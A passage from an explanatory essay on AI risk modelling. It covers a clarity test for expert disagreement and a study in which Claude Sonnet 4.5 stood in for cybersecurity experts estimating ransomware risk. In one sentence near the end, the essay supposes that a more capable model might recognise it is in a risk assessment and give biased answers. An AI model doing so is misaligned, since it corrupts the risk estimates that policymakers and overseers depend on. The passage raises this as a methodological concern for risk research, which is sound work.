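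Ben's restatement wouldn't pass the clarity test, because "able to stop them" depends on what people could have done. But it is clear enough to show where he and Ana disagree. If they started arguing about "able", the moderator could bar that word too.

The test is less decisive when values are involved. Ana and Ben might agree about everything that will happen, while she considers permanent reliance on AI advice a catastrophe and he doesn't. If the moderator bars "catastrophe", they can argue about whether it would be bad. If the moderator also bars "bad", they can argue about whether people ought to prevent it. Chalmers accepts that some disputes involve concepts so basic that the disputes can't be stated in simpler terms. "Ought" may be one of these concepts, so Ana and Ben could have no simpler words left and still have a real disagreement.

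The test also needs a moderator and a fair amount of time for each pair of experts, so it makes most sense for a few premises where the answers are far apart and the reasons suggest different readings. It can't make people agree about the world. In the adversarial collaboration, large disagreements remained after weeks of discussion under a shared definition.

### Language models as substitute experts

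Experts are scarce, and these procedures take a lot of their time. In SaferAI's ransomware study, one risk model could require each expert to make 50 estimates, twice. Murray and colleagues therefore also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to do the task as five different cybersecurity experts. On average, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts'. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and in the full risk model, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with Claude's.

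The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the human ones did. Their agreement could be genuine, but Murray and colleagues suggest that the five personas may not have been diverse enough. Because they all came from one model, they may also have read each question the same way. A modeller who used only simulated experts could mistake their agreement for evidence that the question was clear.

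Some of the model's answers suggest that it misread the task. Under the instructions, the hypothetical attacker's AI could solve the named puzzle and all the easier ones, so a harder puzzle should never have led to a lower estimate, but sometimes it did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant the named puzzle was to the attack and partly ignored the easier ones. They also suggest that its estimates may have reflected the puzzles' difficulty better than their own ranking did.

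*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Some had concerns about simulated experts, but there was strong interest in finding out whether they could replace or assist human ones. The report discusses AutoElicit, which uses language models to produce starting estimates for statistical models. Researchers validated it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the nodes in AI risk models might be considerably more ambiguous and context-dependent. "Disempowerment" lacks the agreed definition and the record to check against that a patient's diagnosis usually has.

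Using AI systems to estimate the risk is also circular, because they are built in the same way as the systems that pose it. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. Policymakers may also trust its estimates less than a human expert's, even if they are equally accurate.

Language models could be more useful for finding possible readings of a question than for replacing the experts. A modeller could ask several language models to restate a draft question and list the assumptions needed to answer it, then show the list to human experts and ask which assumptions they made. The language models might reveal an ambiguity the team had missed, but only the experts can say how they understood the question.
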